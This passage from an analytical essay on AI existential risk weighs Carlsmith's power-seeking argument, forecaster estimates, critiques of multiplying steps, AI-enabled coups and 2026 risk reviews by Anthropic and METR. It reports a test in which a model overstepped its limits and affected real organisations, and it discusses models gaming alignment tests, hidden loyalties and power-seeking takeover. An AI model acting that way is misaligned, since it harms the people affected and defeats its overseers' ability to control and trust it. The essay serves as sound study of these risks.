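A doubter therefore has a better case for waiting than Ord does, but she has to believe that research started after a warning would be at least 70% as useful as research started now. She also has to be confident that the warning will arrive in time. If the chance of that is only 50%, waiting is worth at most about $16 billion to her, which is less than starting now.

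Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there will be no warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people agree on. He wrote that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the people who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky expected no event before AGI to work like an alarm, because respected people would still be saying that AGI was decades away.

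The events of November 2026 partly support him. METR's report changed many people's minds within two weeks, so evidence can evidently do that before AGI arrives, but it didn't produce agreement. Christiano gave a probability of one in three for a single year, Erdil gave 10–20% for a related event over three years, and others doubted that AI explained most of the acceleration.

A government could avoid the need for agreement by choosing its own warning signs in advance, such as the two that Sarma and colleagues suggest. But people can still dispute whether a sign has appeared, as Anthropic's case shows. Its policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed that line, while Anthropic said in its filing that it might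 cross it imminently.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) holds in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come too late, and he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If the important questions will stay unanswered, that is a reason not to wait for answers, even for someone who puts the risk at 1%. The same uncertainty also makes 50% hard to defend against a much lower figure.

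The case for delaying costly measures that are hard to repeat is stronger than the case for delaying research. Research can produce some of the missing evidence, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic did. A pause in AI development uses up political support that may be harder to win a second time. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, although he agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan.

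## From arrival to danger

The doubter's conditional risk of 5% is invented, as are her dates. She could accept every forecast of early arrival and still think the danger negligible if she had good reason to believe that advanced AI would be safe.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the danger step by step. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans that accurately account for what they could gain from power over people. He called them *APS systems*, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

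Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system whose goal is wrong could therefore have a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup.

His argument consists of six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the claims before it are true.

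1. *Arrival.* It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. *Incentives.* People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. *Difficulty.* APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. *Damage.* Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
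5. *Disempowerment.* This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

Carlsmith gave difficulty 40% because he saw reasons for and against it. Developers choose systems by how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' goals, so he expected a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build. But training strongly against visible misbehaviour might help a lot, and fear of lawsuits or regulation would put companies off doubtful systems. Partly because he expected smaller incidents to give warning first, he left a 35% chance that damage never reaches a trillion dollars. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might well contain even that much damage before it spread.

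Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in comments on a draft he gave his full range as 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

### What doubt about arrival can do

Carlsmith's probabilities for the last five claims multiply to 7.9%, which is his conditional risk and not far above the doubter's 5%. The next table changes only the probability of the first claim.

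| Arrival credence by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.9% |
| 65% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 49% (the doubter) | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 1.3% | 0.1% |

The doubter's 49% comes from her original timeline, if we treat transformative AI as equivalent to APS systems. She puts the chance of arrival in the coming decade at only 2%, but her estimate of catastrophe by 2070 is still three-quarters of Carlsmith's, because her doubt is mostly about the next twenty years and the risk comes later.

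To get the total below 0.1% by doubting arrival alone, she would have to put the probability of arrival by 2070 below about 1.3%, which means a hazard rate below roughly 1 in 3,500 per year for the next 44 years. Few people held such a view in 2021, and it is harder to hold now. Carlsmith's definition requires less than AGI, since an APS system needs to beat the best humans at only some of the tasks that bring power. AI agents already carry out long plans and have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

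Someone who is certain of arrival can still put the overall risk at 0.1%, but only by assigning low enough probabilities to the other five claims, such as 25% each. So the nearer arrival looks, the more a person who dismisses the risk has to rely on arguments about incentives, alignment and whether people could regain control.

Earlier arrival can't raise the estimate very far either. Raising the probability of arrival from 65% to 100% multiplies Carlsmith's total by about 1.5, while certainty about the other five claims would multiply it by almost 13. Certain arrival would have raised his estimate only to 7.9%, or just under 10% with the one or two points he allowed for routes outside the six claims. He later revised his estimate to above 10%, so he must have become more worried about something besides arrival, though he didn't publish new figures for the separate claims.

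### The same six claims, rated by others

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of its superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and rate its claims. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their median estimates with his own. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, had also reviewed the report and given estimates for the same claims.

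| Claim | Superforecasters | Carlsmith (2021) | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Damage | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| *All six multiplied* | 0.2% | 5.1% | 30% |
| *The last five multiplied (conditional risk)* | 0.26% | 7.9% | 46% |

Lifland and Carlsmith gave arrival the same probability, but Lifland's total is six times as high as Carlsmith's. The superforecasters thought arrival more likely than either did, but their total is by far the lowest. Across the three columns, the arrival figures differ by a factor of 1.2 and the risks conditional on arrival by a factor of almost 180. The earlier persuasion tournament showed a milder version of this pattern.

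Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about the last two claims. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% for him and 10.4% for them. He thinks such a disaster has a 40% chance of growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while they think 5%. They also put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Substituting his 95% raises the product of all their estimates to 0.5%.

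He has moved somewhat towards their estimates. He admits that higher estimates would have made him more confident, so consistency requires him to become less confident when theirs are lower. He hasn't moved far, because their written arguments didn't persuade him, he is unsure how much weight their numbers deserve on questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

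The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress doesn't resolve their disagreement with Carlsmith, because it bears mainly on their forecasts of arrival, which they already thought more likely than he did. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether people can regain control after an AI failure that causes a trillion dollars in damage.

When asked directly for the chance that all six claims are true, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their medians. Using the product, their conditional risk is about 0.26%, and the dismissal threshold for the $10 billion programme rises from 0.6% to roughly 12%. Using the direct answer, the risk is about 1.25% and the threshold is roughly 2.4%. Both thresholds are far below the 80% chance they gave for arrival, but that 80% covers the years to 2070, and few programmes started now would stay useful for that long.

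### Uncertainty about each step

The health economist Alex Bates thinks that multiplying single best guesses gives a misleading picture. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, he surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps much like Carlsmith's, but he asked them to assume that AGI is invented and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then replaced each single figure with a range and ran the ranges through the model. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

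Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe takes five steps, and each step has a true probability of either 10% or 90%. We don't know which, so each step's probability averages 50%. If the steps are independent, there are 32 equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

| Steps at 90% | Combinations out of 32 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 59% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.7% |
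| 2 or fewer | 16 | under 0.1% |

In 26 of the 32 combinations, the risk is below 1%, because a single low-probability step greatly reduces it. The average over all 32 is 3.1%, and more than half of that comes from the one combination in which every step is at 90%.

The main weakness of the argument is that a person who doesn't know which combination is real should act on the average across all of them. In the example that average is 3.1%, the same figure she would get by multiplying five 50% probabilities together. Learning that most possible worlds are safe doesn't lower it. Similarly, a traveller who hears that one airline in 32 loses most of its planes would not choose an airline at random, even if the others were very safe.

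The result also depends on treating the steps as independent. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges too, and warned that it misses some of the correlations. For example, if AI turns out to be hard to align, it may also be hard to stop, for the same reasons. If the probabilities of the five steps in the example are always high together or low together, the average risk is about 30%, almost ten times as high as when the steps are independent, even though the estimates for each step are the same.

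Bates acknowledges much of this. He says that his result holds only if the danger is a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads, and that 1.6% isn't negligible. He says he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of death. The criticism doesn't undermine his practical advice, which is that funders should spend less on predicting when AI will arrive and more on finding out whether we are in a high-risk or a low-risk world, starting with whether alignment is easy.

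### Does multiplying steps mislead?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him roughly an even chance at each and multiplied these to get about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he first seemed, so Silver should have put the chance of surviving the fourth well above half.

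Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes him dividing it into three mistakes. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and they are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Because of this reluctance, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages. For example, six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, but splitting each stage in two and giving every new stage 80% lowers the result to 7%.

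The essay replies to a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. The blogger knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, since he had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when a story needs many things to go wrong. The researcher answers that saying "given the earlier stages" doesn't guarantee that one has really imagined them. The essay also shows that multiplying stages can make disaster look likely. If people must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of survival seems modest for any one year, the chance of disaster comes out at 63%.

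Rob Bensinger made a blunter objection in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought a 5% estimate was far too low because it implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, when the world seems to him to be heading for one. Carlsmith replied that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. Another commenter noted that good forecasters often break questions down, and that in geopolitics this usually corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

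Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, objected that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for humanity to lose control. Soares would instead ask what must go right for humanity to keep it, and he thinks the list is long. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%. Lifland similarly argued that it isn't enough for one company to build safe systems, because the world has to reach a state in which nobody deploys dangerous ones. If twenty organisations each have a 95% chance of keeping their systems under control, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 36%.

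Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary and that he could have stressed it more. He also accepted that his figure is a lower bound because it leaves out other routes. Almost any disaster of this kind involves great damage, disempowerment and catastrophe, so a missing route would have to be one where his claims about incentives or difficulty don't hold. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or deploy one by accident. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5%.

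He also rewrote the argument with three claims instead of six, and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He says this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Comparing direct estimates with products gives some idea of the size of the effect. The people Bates surveyed put the risk at 23.2% when asked directly, but multiplying their answers gave 18.7%. For those who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times their product. Neither comparison shows which method is closer to the truth, but both suggest that multiplying lowers estimates, sometimes by a lot. This effect can't explain why Lifland's total and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of 150, since both come from multiplying probabilities for the same six claims.

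### Gaps in the case for danger

A skeptic of AI risk who no longer argues that AI will arrive late needs arguments about what AI would be like. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, collected several in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). She reduces the usual case for risk to three steps: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably gain control of the future. She then lists what she sees as gaps in this case, while allowing that someone may be able to fill them.

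Her first doubt is about what "pursuing a goal" means. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a weak sense, while a machine that upgraded your house, bought research and built a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees would pursue it in a strong sense. Only the strong sense makes nearly any goal dangerous, and she sees no clear reason for the market to favour it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI system might likewise run Walmart's finances with plans and forecasts, as a good manager would, and never consider seizing the world's resources for the company.

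Grace's second doubt is about how bad slightly wrong goals would be. People's values already differ, and people don't usually call a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe, so an AI system's values would only need to fall somewhere within the human range to avoid one. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component such as boredom might produce a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators, which learn from examples, almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, the errors may be small.

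Grace notes the obvious exception herself. A system might understand what its trainers want and act accordingly only until it was free to do something else, and its real goals could be almost anything. The comparison with faces doesn't address this case, because it concerns what a system has learned about human values, not how it uses that knowledge.

These doubts are mostly reasons to lower Carlsmith's figures for incentives and difficulty, and he had already given a 60% chance that safe systems wouldn't be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Grace also described how the world might look if she was right about goals. Customers would mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as the text and image generators of 2022 did, and companies could easily build AI that didn't act on its own. The market has since moved towards agents that work for hours without supervision instead.

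In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The harm was far less than a trillion dollars of damage, but the incident shows a capable system doing things that neither its makers nor its users wanted.

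Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that after a wave of such incidents OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, a response that fits Carlsmith's more hopeful reasoning. She is much less reassured about measurement. There is no agreed way to test whether more powerful systems would try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to pass them.

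### When the AI obeys

Carlsmith deliberately left out disasters in which AI does what its owners want and the owners are the problem. For that danger, the claim about difficulty drops out. If the two kinds of disaster don't overlap, the total risk is

P(arrival) × (risk from AI that escapes control + risk from people who command it),

so arrival raises the second part even if every system obeys.

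Until now, anyone seizing a country by force has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. An insider at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the government and army later adopt. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who might stop it.

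Better alignment doesn't automatically help, because a would-be ruler wants obedient machines. It helps if developers train systems to refuse illegal orders, and if outsiders can check that nobody has trained in an exception. Some of the corrections that Carlsmith expects after an AI failure, such as recalls and new laws, would also be weaker here, since the person causing the harm might control the institutions responsible for them.

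Estimates of the risk that people will use AI to seize power are even less developed than estimates of the risk from misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the chance of disaster from people misusing AI, which includes more than seizing power, is 8%, and he puts the chance from misaligned AI at 2.6%. On those figures, solving the alignment problem completely would remove only about a quarter of the combined risk.

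In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, almost 70% expect the leading AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over states (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026). Only 5% think that courts, regulators and other domestic institutions will keep up with AI. More than 70% say a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

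These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and an organisation could be the most powerful one that isn't a state and still be far from able to override every state. The respondents also split almost evenly on who will have the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% expect a few actors to control it, and 54% expect dozens of states and other groups to have it. If only a few control it, one of them might take over. A takeover looks harder with dozens, but it becomes more likely that somebody uses AI to build a weapon that the others can't defend against.

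### Low risk while capabilities are limited

Few organisations have tried to assess the danger from AI systems that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's own models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It first claims that the models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe misalignment would probably have been discovered, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from milder kinds. Even so, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

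Three METR researchers checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

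Someone can rate the risk from today's AI models as low and still worry greatly about later ones. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that view from a senior member of Anthropic's staff.

In Carlsmith's terms, METR is reassuring mainly because it doubts that current systems could disempower anyone, and hardly at all because it is confident they wouldn't try. Anyone who relies on this reassurance is therefore still relying on a forecast that AI won't soon become capable enough for its goals to matter, so it isn't an independent reason to be calm about early arrival.

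The limit of what models can do is also getting harder to measure. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from an earlier model very low but not negligible, a judgment based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and noticed that it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

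By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement about the July models therefore gives little assurance about the models Anthropic will train in 2027.
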